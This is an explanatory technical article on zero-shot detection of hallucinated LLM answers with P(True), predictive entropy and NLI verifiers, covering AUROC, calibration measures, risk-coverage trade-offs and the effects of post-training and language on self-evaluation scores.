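# NLI verifiers, predictive entropy and P(True) as detectors of hallucinated answers

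## Hallucinated answers, verifiers and how detectors are scored

A large language model usually answers a question by producing text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. This procedure does not check the finished answer against the facts, and models regularly produce answers that read well but are wrong, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes them as plausible falsehoods. For question answering, a hallucinated answer can be defined as a fluent, plausible answer that is factually incorrect. Under this definition, "I don't know" is not a hallucination, even if it is unhelpful.

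A verifier module scores an answer from a model, called the generator, and decides whether a system shows the answer, withholds it or has it checked further. P(True), predictive entropy and natural language inference (NLI) can each supply the score without task-specific training.

The example here uses invented numbers and will recur below. A user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". If the user asked the same question many times, the model would answer "Sydney" with probability 0.45, "It's Sydney" with probability 0.25 and "Canberra" with probability 0.30. The model sometimes gives the correct answer, but the wrong one has a total probability of 0.70, split between two wordings.

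### Errors that change and errors that repeat

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call this kind of error a confabulation, meaning an answer that is wrong and also arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. Their Oxford research group, OATML, describes a simple test in a blog post of the same name, which is to ask again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes.

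Some wrong answers pass that test. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers per question and found some wrong answers that varied and others that stayed the same. Asked who composed "The Mission", a model answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, but the composer was Ennio Morricone. Asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered baseball all three times, but he plays football. The second case is a consistent error, a wrong answer that the generator repeats across samples. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these errors from confabulations because they suspect different causes, such as a common misconception in the training data or a systematic failure of reasoning.

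The distinction matters because any detector that relies on disagreement between samples gets little signal when they agree. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) go further in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, concluding that existing detectors pick up consistency rather than correctness.

Darshan and colleagues measured how often errors are consistent in four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. Among the questions where every sample was wrong, the share with a dominant repeated answer was between 59% and 77% for three of the models. The lower figures, down to 16%, all came from the fourth model, Dream. Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. Of 347 questions that both Dream and another model, LLaDA, got wrong, 181 drew a repeated error from LLaDA and a changing one from Dream, while only 17 showed the reverse.

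Larger models do not clearly avoid consistent errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted both kinds of error in Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that changed between samples became much rarer with size, while consistent errors held steady or rose slightly and so made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Neither study measured whether this continues in today's far larger closed models.

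These counts also depend on how much agreement researchers require before they call an error consistent. Tan and colleagues require the generator's greedy answer (produced by always taking the likeliest next token) and 15 further samples all to mean the same thing. Darshan and colleagues require only two matching answers out of three. In the Australia example, three samples all name Sydney about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34), and Darshan and colleagues would then record a repeated error. Fifteen samples all name Sydney only about once in 200 tries, so Tan and colleagues would nearly always record a changing error. Consistency is a matter of degree, so percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

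### False, or merely unsupported

So far "wrong" has meant wrong about the world. In summarisation, or when a system retrieves documents and answers from them, researchers often use it to mean that the given source doesn't support the answer. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who studies open questions might call it true.

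Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish factuality (agreement with the world) from source faithfulness (support from the given text). An answer can have either property without the other. Suppose the Australian question comes with a travel article that wrongly names Sydney as the capital. The answer "Sydney" is supported but false. If the article covers only the Opera House, "Canberra" is true but unsupported. A verifier that compares answers with documents tests support, and it tests truth only to the extent that the documents are right and cover the question.

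The usual labels for this, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", are easy to misread because papers define them differently. In the older usage that Liu and colleagues trace, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) apply "intrinsic" to anything the supplied context does not support and "extrinsic" to claims unsupported by what the model should have learned in training. "Factual error" and "lack of support" are safer terms.

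A verdict can cover a whole output or a single claim. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature (Jon Fosse won it) and correctly describes Murakami's novels in the same sentence. By their definition, one false claim makes the whole output a hallucination. A single verdict is enough for an answer as short as "Sydney", but a paragraph may need one for each claim.

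### What a verifier has to work with

A verifier's score is useful only if the system acts on it. Agnimo and colleagues list the common responses to a doubtful answer, which are to abstain, pass it to a further check or trigger a document search. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a system with two thresholds. It accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to an oracle, a costly but trustworthy judge.

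A detector is "zero-shot" here if computing its score requires no labelled examples of right and wrong answers from the task and no fitting to the task. The models it uses may still have been trained on other data, as an NLI model is on general pairs of sentences. A single method can also have both zero-shot and supervised versions. Farquhar and colleagues put a few worked examples from the task into their P(True) prompt and describe that version as supervised "in-context", so their P(True) results are not zero-shot.

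What a verifier can compute depends on how much of the generator its operator can see. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 16 detectors, use three levels:

- **Black-box access** gives the output text and nothing else, though the operator can ask again and collect more samples.
- **Gray-box access** adds probabilities, either for single tokens or for whole sequences.
- **White-box access** adds the model's internals, such as hidden states and attention maps.

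The level of access depends on the interface as much as on the model. According to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), commercial interfaces commonly expose token probabilities but not internal states. Farquhar and colleagues could not get even the probabilities from GPT-4 when they ran their experiments. Studies also label access differently. Agnimo and colleagues have no gray category and classify every method that needs token probabilities as "white-box".

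P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Unless stated otherwise, the model that generated the answer also judges it.

Predictive entropy measures how widely the generator's probability is spread over the complete answers it might give, and researchers usually estimate it from samples. Semantic entropy refines this measure by first grouping answers with the same meaning, so that "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" count as one.

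An NLI model is a classifier, separate from the generator, that labels one text (the premise) as entailing, contradicting or neutral towards another (the hypothesis). The premise can be a document or retrieved passage (evidence-based NLI) or other answers sampled from the generator (sample-based NLI).

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

To compare such different signals, most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots true positives against false positives. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one.

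Suppose a detector gives two correct answers trust scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1. Some studies, including Li and colleagues', score the risk of hallucination instead of trust. The wrong answer in each pair should then score higher, and AUROC stays the same.

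AUROC averages over all the wrong answers in the test set, so it depends on the mix of errors as well as on the detector. A detector that scores 0.9 on confabulations and 0.5, which is chance, on consistent errors would score 0.7 overall if the test set held equal numbers of each, and more if it held a larger share of confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues counted every incorrect answer, including consistent errors, which semantic entropy is not suited to detect. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations.

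Scores also depend on how answers are labelled. Li and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label each answer, and dropped abstentions. Darshan and colleagues used string matching to look for the reference answer in the text. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score therefore reflects both the detector and the benchmark, and that scores from different benchmarks are comparable only when the labels, metrics and questions are similar enough. Comparisons between detectors within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies.

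### Scores that mean what they say

A verifier that puts 0.9 on an answer invites its user to expect nine such answers in ten to be correct. Calibration is the degree to which that holds. In the definition that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, adopt, a predictor is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

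$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE can change considerably with the choice of bins. With ten equal bins, each of the four answers above falls in its own bin, the gaps are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, and ECE is 0.35. With two bins divided at 0.5, the three higher scores average 0.73 against an accuracy of 0.67, the remaining score of 0.2 is off by 0.2, and ECE falls to 0.10. Four answers are far too few for a real estimate, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list sensitivity to bins among the measure's known faults at any sample size.

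The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score for the four answers is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.175. Lower is better, and poor calibration and poor separation both raise the score.

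Good ranking does not imply good calibration, because AUROC uses only the order of the scores. If all four scores are divided by 1,000, their order does not change and AUROC is still 0.75. But the detector now gives every answer less than a 0.1% chance of being right when half of them are, and the Brier score rises to about 0.50. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes an extreme case, with perfect AUROC across 10,000 answers and no confidence above 0.001. Good calibration does not imply good ranking either, as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) points out. A detector that scores all four answers 0.5 has an ECE of zero but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

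Researchers disagree about which property to report. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, and complain that none of the nine recent model families whose technical reports they checked gave any calibration figure. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because confidence signals often rank answers well even when their values are on the wrong scale. AUROC is hard to avoid as a starting point for the three signals here, since entropy and entailment scores are not probabilities of being correct, and ECE does not apply to them until someone uses labelled answers to convert them. P(True) is intended as a probability of being correct, so it is fair to assess its calibration directly.

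### What abstaining buys

The operator of a verifier mostly wants to know how many errors get through, and how many questions go unanswered as the price. The risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of predictions that the system keeps, and selective risk as the average loss on those, which for right-or-wrong answers is the error rate. Lowering the threshold on the same four answers gives:

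| Scores kept | Coverage | Wrong answers kept | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 50% | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 75% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| all four | 100% | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The area under the curve for this small set is the average of the four risks, 0.33. A perfect ordering would give 0.21. Farquhar and colleagues show the same trade-off by plotting accuracy, rather than risk, on the questions that remain after the system refuses the most doubtful ones, so a larger area is better in their version.

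Detectors with the same AUROC can differ on this curve. Suppose one detector ranks four answers, from most to least trusted, as correct, wrong, wrong, correct, and another ranks them wrong, correct, correct, wrong. Both have an AUROC of 0.5. If a system shows only the most trusted answer, that answer is correct with the first detector and wrong with the second.

For this reason, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) treats behaviour under abstention as the key measure for deployment. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, the error rate at 50% coverage fell from 0.462 with a likelihood-based score to 0.321 with a second-stage self-check by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With errors capped at 10%, the self-check raised coverage from 0.2% to 9.6%, which still left more than nine in ten questions unanswered.

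## The case for P(True), in which the model judges its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, came to P(True) through multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's large models gave well-calibrated probabilities when they could see lettered options. But choosing among options only requires comparing them, and a model can prefer (B) to (A) and (C) without judging whether (B) is right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. It worked better to ask the model whether a single option was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on that task, apart from some overconfidence near the extremes. To get P(True), the researchers asked a model the same true-or-false question about an answer it had just written.

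### From a sampled answer to a score

The procedure takes two calls to the generator:

1. The operator asks the question ("What is the capital of Australia?") and samples an answer ("Sydney").
2. The operator writes a new prompt that repeats the question, adds "Proposed Answer: Sydney" and asks whether the proposed answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". The prompt breaks off where the label should come.
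3. Instead of letting the model write on, the operator reads the probability it gives to the "True" label as the next token.

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_T$ and $z_F$ are the logits of the two labels and all other tokens are ignored, then

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{e^{z_T}}{e^{z_T}+e^{z_F}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_T-z_F)}}=\sigma(z_T-z_F)$$

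where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $z_T-z_F$ is the log-odds of True over False. Suppose the log-odds for "Sydney" are 1.0. "True" is then about 2.7 times as likely as "False", and P(True) is 0.73. Log-odds of 0 would give 0.5, and log-odds of −2 would give 0.12.

Each answer is scored in a separate query, so the scores of rival answers need not add up to one. The same model might give "Canberra" 0.88. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked models about the four options of multiple-choice questions one at a time. With P(True) and with two methods that asked for confidence in words or percentages, the four scores added up to well over 100% on average, though only one option could be right.

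### Three versions under one name

The zero-shot version shows the model only the question and the proposed answer. The few-shot version begins with worked examples, each with a question, a proposed answer and the correct label. Either prompt can also include several other answers that the model sampled for the same question, introduced as "brainstormed ideas", before the model judges one of them. Kadavath and colleagues compared these versions on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, Python programming and Lambada, a test of guessing a missing word in a passage.

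Zero-shot scores from the 52-billion-parameter model separated right answers from wrong ones, but a typical score lay close to 0.5, and on arithmetic nearly every answer scored above 0.5. The scores were therefore useful for ranking answers but not as probabilities. Although they were called zero-shot, the prompt contained six hand-written worked examples, some of which resembled the test questions. The examples did not come from the benchmarks, but a prompt with no examples is a harder test.

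Adding twenty examples from the benchmark improved calibration much more than AUROC. The examples may show the model how often answers to such questions are right, which would shift all its scores to a better level but give it little information about any particular answer. On programming and school mathematics, however, where answers are long, the fixed prompt identified correct answers better than the twenty examples did.

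Showing the model five samples improved the scores markedly on short answers and less on long ones, which are harder to compare because two programs can look quite different and both be right. Combining the five samples with the twenty examples gave the best Brier score on every task. But the samples require extra calls, and they provide the same evidence that entropy uses. In the Australian example, about five out of six lists of samples would contain mostly Sydney, so a model that treated frequency as a sign of truth would become more confident in the wrong answer.

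Later papers often report "P(True)" without saying which version they used. Farquhar and colleagues used worked examples, while *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses none and asks the model for "Yes" or "No" instead of "True" or "False". Two figures reported as P(True) may therefore come from rather different methods.

### Why judging could be easier than answering

P(True) can add something only if a model can recognise that an answer it has just produced is wrong. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, explain this ability by analogy with human memory. A person who cannot recall Australia's capital may still recognise that "Sydney" is wrong on hearing it. Producing an answer is like recall, while judging it is like recognition, because the model now processes the question and the complete answer together and can assess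 how well they fit. Under greedy decoding, the probabilities that produced an answer always favour it, so they give no reason to think it is wrong, but the model can still reject the answer when it evaluates it separately.

In their experiment, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 75.5% of some 7,200 trivia questions correctly, then judged each answer with a yes or a no. It accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. At these rates, about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong, so a "no" was worth acting on. However, the rejections caught only about a third of the errors, and accuracy among the accepted answers would be about 82%, a modest gain. This is a reason to use the probability of "yes" rather than the word alone, since a verifier can then set its threshold well above 0.5.

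More encouragingly, Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved with model size on almost every task, across models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. This improvement was not guaranteed, because better models make subtler mistakes. When models of each size judged answers from every other size, answers from small models were always easier to classify, and large models were better judges. The large models' skill as judges more than made up for the difficulty of their own answers. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than answers overall, and this gap also widened as models grew, which the researchers took as a sign that verification was improving faster than generation.

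That trend rests on four sizes of one model family. Some of the measures can also make small models look better than they are. For example, a model that gets nearly every programming problem wrong can earn an excellent Brier score by giving every answer a near-zero probability of being correct. Results from newer models partly support the trend. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Xie and colleagues found that AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.859 between Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and from 0.775 to 0.814 between Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion. When the models also had retrieved documents, however, the smaller Qwen3 scored 0.863 and the larger one 0.835.

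The check also takes little compute. Xie and colleagues have the model generate a single token, so most of the compute goes to processing the question and answer a second time. Predictive entropy requires generating several complete answers.

P(True) also scores a specific answer, whereas entropy gives the question about Australia's capital one score, whichever answer the user sees. A detector using P(True) can therefore accept "Canberra" and reject "Sydney". Kadavath and colleagues also built a question-level score, which predicts whether the model knows the answer before it has proposed one, but this required training on 30 sampled answers per question. Because P(True) does not depend on disagreement between samples, it could in principle give a low score to an error the model makes consistently. However, the same researchers noticed that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible,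 which makes such a low score less likely.

### Calibration after post-training

Almost all the 2022 results come from pretrained (base) models, which have learned only to predict text. Assistant models also go through post-training, usually instruction tuning (training on example requests and responses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested RLHF models and found them badly miscalibrated. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. For example, it reduces log-odds of 5 to 2, which lowers P(True) from 0.993 to 0.88. The correction makes every score less extreme without changing AUROC. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the scores in ways that no single temperature could correct.

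Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the damage in six newer models, comparing each base version with its instruction-tuned counterpart on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They asked for P(True) on every option, right or wrong, and computed ECE over all of them:

| Model | ECE, base version | ECE, tuned version in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 |
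| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 |

Calibration is worse in every tuned model than in its base version, and the average ECE rises from about 0.10 to 0.29. The increase varies greatly between models. Only a quarter of the options are correct, so a model that was certain every option was correct would have an ECE of 0.75, and the small Gemma comes close to that. Part of the difference could come from the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns, so the researchers also ran the tuned models without it. Removing it improved the calibration of P(True) in three models and worsened it in the other three, but all six remained worse than their base versions, so the tuning is evidently the main cause.

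Xie and colleagues found the same combination of fair ranking and poor calibration in five instruction-tuned models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA without documents, AUROC ranged from 0.748 to 0.859 and ECE from 0.181 to 0.411. The scores bunched near zero and one, which makes a threshold hard to use. When Qwen3 4B looked up documents only for answers below a chosen confidence, raising that threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with lookups only from 25% to about 31%.

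Their explanation is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning push a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, which favours calibration, while reinforcement learning pushes probability towards whatever earns more reward, even by a small margin. Repeated updates can then turn a slight advantage into near-certainty. To test this, they trained Qwen3 4B further in three ways on the same seven benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809, and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, lowered it to 0.785.

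The experiment is stronger evidence that supervised training restores calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it. ECE also fell under GRPO, to 0.135, and DPO, to 0.117, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. The starting model had also already been trained with GRPO. The improvement from supervised training is not zero-shot, because the training data included self-evaluation examples from the benchmarks.

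Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward is designed for it. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that derives its reward from the model's own token-level confidence and improves calibration without reducing accuracy on mathematical and multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still expect standard training to keep harming calibration as long as developers optimise accuracy without measuring calibration. The raw P(True) of a tuned open-weight model is best treated as a ranking score until someone has checked it against labelled answers.

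### Which tokens count

The formula leaves several implementation choices open, and some of them change the result considerably. One is whether to ignore tokens other than the two labels. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.30, "False" 0.11, and tokens that begin other replies the remaining 0.59. The raw score is 0.30, but dividing it by the combined probability of the two labels gives 0.73. The raw score depends both on how the model judges the answer and on how likely it is to reply in the requested form.

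For some models this matters more than any other detail. Xie and colleagues compared the two scores and found that using the share raised AUROC for Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA from 0.520, barely better than guessing, to 0.775. For GLM-4 9B, on the same questions, the difference was 0.001. Their method cannot rank some answers, because they read only the 20 most likely tokens and count a missing label as zero. Every answer for which "Yes" is on the list and "No" is not therefore gets a score of exactly 1.

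Labels also come in several forms. "True", "true" and the same words with a leading space can all be different tokens. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, take the largest logit on each side:

$$P(\text{True})=\sigma\Bigl(\max_{t\in T}\ell_t-\max_{f\in F}\ell_f\Bigr)$$

Here $T$ and $F$ are the sets of tokens that count as "True" and "False", and $\ell$ is a token's logit. The alternative is to sum the probabilities of all the forms on each side. If two forms of "True" each have a logit of 2 and the only likely form of "False" has a logit of 1, the largest-logit rule gives 0.73 and summing gives 0.84. With four forms on each side, the choice can move the log-odds by at most ln 4, or about 1.4, in either direction. That shift can move an answer across a threshold, but it matters little when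 the scores are already near zero or one.

In a chat format, the calibration of P(True) can also depend on where the answer appears. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers either as the model's own turn or as part of the user's message. Placing them in the user's message lowered the ECE of P(True) by 0.098 on average on MMLU, and by 0.077 for GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI.

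A single template setting can make the score almost useless. Yeom and colleagues turned on Qwen3 8B's "thinking" mode, in which the model normally writes out its reasoning first, but read P(True) from the first token without letting it reason. On the same answers as before, AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.572 and the median score from 1.000 to 0.516. ECE improved from 0.236 to 0.143, so someone monitoring only calibration would have thought the change helped.

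### One answer, six languages

Yeom and colleagues studied mainly how P(True) is affected by the languages of the question, the response and the instruction that asks for the verdict. Earlier evaluations usually changed all three at once. Yeom and colleagues varied them independently across English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, using ten instruction-tuned open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 960 questions from each of three benchmarks in all 36 combinations of question and response language, then judged every answer under six verifier instructions. This produced about a million answers and 6.2 million scores. The verifier prompt had no worked examples, so the study is also an unusually large test of zero-shot P(True).

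LSQA contains questions about the history, geography, society and celebrities of particular language communities, and MMMLU is a translated version of MMLU. The last column below, added for comparison, gives the calculated Brier score of a detector that assigns every answer the same score, equal to the benchmark's average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
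|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSQA | 0.511 | 0.799 | 0.270 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
| MMMLU | 0.523 | 0.691 | 0.369 | 0.377 | 0.249 |
| TriviaQA | 0.316 | 0.822 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.216 |

P(True) ranks answers quite well on two of the three benchmarks, but its unadjusted probabilities are worse on all three than giving every answer the same constant probability. Unreliable labels explain some of this, but probably not most of it. On LSQA and TriviaQA, another language model graded the answers. In a sample, it accepted 5.7 and 7.7 percentage points fewer answers, respectively, than human reviewers did, which makes P(True) look more overconfident than it is. On MMMLU, the reviewers found major defects in 38 of the 144 question versions they audited, mostly mistranslated or corrupted options.

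Language affected ranking and calibration differently. When the requested response language matched that of the question or the verifier instruction, AUROC rose by about 0.02 to 0.03 on LSQA and TriviaQA, and the direction was the same for nearly all the models. Calibration did not improve on either benchmark. Changing only the language of the verifier instruction, with the answers held fixed, moved average AUROC by at most 0.02 but ECE by up to 0.04. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three benchmarks, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the highest.

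P(True) varies much more for single models and answers than the averages suggest. Switching only the verifier instruction away from English moved Llama 3.2 3B from second to ninth of the ten models on ECE. Among 109 answers checked by human reviewers, the widest swing was for a French answer that correctly dated the Great Fire of London to September 1666. P(True) for that answer was 1.00 under English and French instructions, 0.18 under Korean, 0.03 under Japanese, 0.0001 under Chinese and nearly zero under Hindi.

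The labels stayed in English throughout, which may have contributed to these swings. Translating them would cause a different problem, because most of the models' tokenizers split the translated words into several tokens. In nine of the ten models, reading only the first token would score just the first letter of the French labels.

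## The case for predictive entropy, which measures how far sampled answers spread

P(True) requires asking the model to judge an answer, and the score changes with the wording, label tokens and language of that request. Predictive entropy needs no such request because it measures only how widely the model's sampled answers to the original question spread.

For a question $x$ and every answer $s$ that the generator might produce, predictive entropy is

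$$H(S\mid x)=-\sum_{s}p(s\mid x)\,\ln p(s\mid x)$$

The surprisal of an answer, $-\ln p(s\mid x)$, is small for likely answers and large for rare ones. Entropy is the average surprisal, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A generator that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its probability evenly among $n$ answers has an entropy of $\ln n$. In the Australian example, "Sydney" (0.45), "It's Sydney" (0.25) and "Canberra" (0.30) contribute 0.36, 0.35 and 0.36, for a total of 1.07 nats. The maximum for three answers is 1.10, so by this measure the answers are spread almost as widely as possible.

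### Estimating the entropy from samples

Nobody can carry out that sum for a real generator, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, faced this problem in machine translation and speech recognition and replaced the sum with an average over samples. The operator draws $N$ answers, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each, and averages the results:

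$$\hat H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(s_i\mid x),\qquad \ln p(s\mid x)=\sum_{l}\ln p(s_l\mid s_{<l},x)$$

Here $s_l$ is the token at position $l$ and $s_{<l}$ are the tokens before it. If ten samples contain "Sydney" five times, "It's Sydney" twice and "Canberra" three times, the estimate is 1.04 nats, close to the true 1.07. The estimate is often much less accurate, because rare answers have large surprisals. An answer with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 nats to the sum each time it turns up.

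Malinin and Gales also give a steadier estimator. At each position in a sampled answer, it uses the entropy of the whole next-token distribution instead of the surprisal of the sampled token. Both estimators approach the same value as the number of samples grows.

Token-level entropy is a simpler quantity that is easy to confuse with predictive entropy. It measures the spread of the next token at a single position. Suppose that "Sydney" and "Canberra" are one token each and that "It's Sydney" is three ("It", "'s", "Sydney"). All the model's uncertainty is then at the first token, and once it has written "It", the rest is certain. An operator who looked only at the last position of "It's Sydney" would see no uncertainty.

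The perplexity of a single text is the exponential of its average surprisal per token, so the perplexity of "Sydney" is 1/0.45, or 2.2. It measures how expected that answer was, but doesn't show what the alternatives were or whether they agreed with it. Kadavath and colleagues tested the logarithm of perplexity on greedy answers as a low-compute detector, and found that correct trivia answers tended to score lower.

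### Dividing by length

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, so long answers have low probabilities and large surprisals. Questions that call for long answers therefore tend to have higher entropy, whether or not the model knows the answer. Malinin and Gales correct for this by dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, so entropy is measured per token.

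Dividing by length assumes that an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) states this assumption explicitly. It is sometimes roughly true, but if a trivia question has a one-word answer, a model that produces a whole sentence may well be more uncertain, and dividing by length removes useful evidence of that. In the paper's tests, the correction had a large effect on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage in anything from a word to a sentence, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all the reference answers are very short.

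The corrected scores are also no longer probabilities, as *MARS* (2024) points out. In the example, "It's Sydney" has three tokens, so its score rises from 0.25 to the cube root of 0.25, about 0.63. "Sydney" stays at 0.45 and "Canberra" at 0.30. The three scores now add up to 1.38, and "It's Sydney" scores higher than "Sydney" even though it is the less common answer. Kuhn and colleagues concede that the correction has little theoretical justification, although it works well in experiments.

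### Why spread should reveal ignorance

The argument for entropy is that a model should answer consistently when it has learned the answer. If training has firmly tied "capital of Australia" to "Canberra", almost every sample will give that answer. A model that hasn't learned this will still produce something that looks like a capital city, but there are several candidates, so its answers will vary. Kadavath and colleagues hypothesize that hallucinations are diverse in this way.

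Farquhar and colleagues give two examples from Llama 2 Chat 70B. When asked which European country has fado as its national music, the model named Portugal every time. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, it answered in one sample that the protein inhibits the mTOR signalling pathway, and in others that it regulates the cell's skeleton, the recombination of chromosomes and the metabolism of fats. The reference answer is that STARD10 transports lipids. The model stated each of its STARD10 answers confidently, and a non-specialist could tell that something was wrong only by comparing them.

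The same pattern appears in averages across many questions. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, Meta's open-weight model family, and counted the distinct meanings among them. On TriviaQA, the average was 1.89 for questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. On CoQA, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77.

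Predictive entropy also uses the generator's ordinary output and does not require the model to judge its answers, so the operator needs no verdict prompt, label tokens or labelled examples.

Wide spread is better evidence that a model does not know the answer than agreement is that it does, since consistent errors also produce agreement. But answers can also spread widely because a question has many right answers. For example, a well-informed model may give a different answer each time to "Name a celebrated civil rights leader", one of the worked examples in Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) prompt.

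Malinin and Gales separate two sources of uncertainty by comparing several models trained on the same task. If every model spreads its answers in the same way, the uncertainty comes from the task, and Malinin and Gales call it data uncertainty. If the models disagree, the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Someone checking a large language model usually has only one generator, and the entropy of its answers combines both kinds of uncertainty.

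### Two hundred samples per question

Kadavath and colleagues tested the hypothesis on their own models by estimating entropy from 200 sampled answers to each question. It worked reasonably well on TriviaQA, where the questions that the 52-billion-parameter model answered correctly had lower entropy on average than those it got wrong, although the two groups overlapped.

On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, low entropy still went with a higher share of working programs for the largest model. But across the four model sizes, AUROC fell as the models grew. The larger models solved harder problems, often with a variety of correct programs, so high entropy no longer meant failure. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer, especially in larger models.

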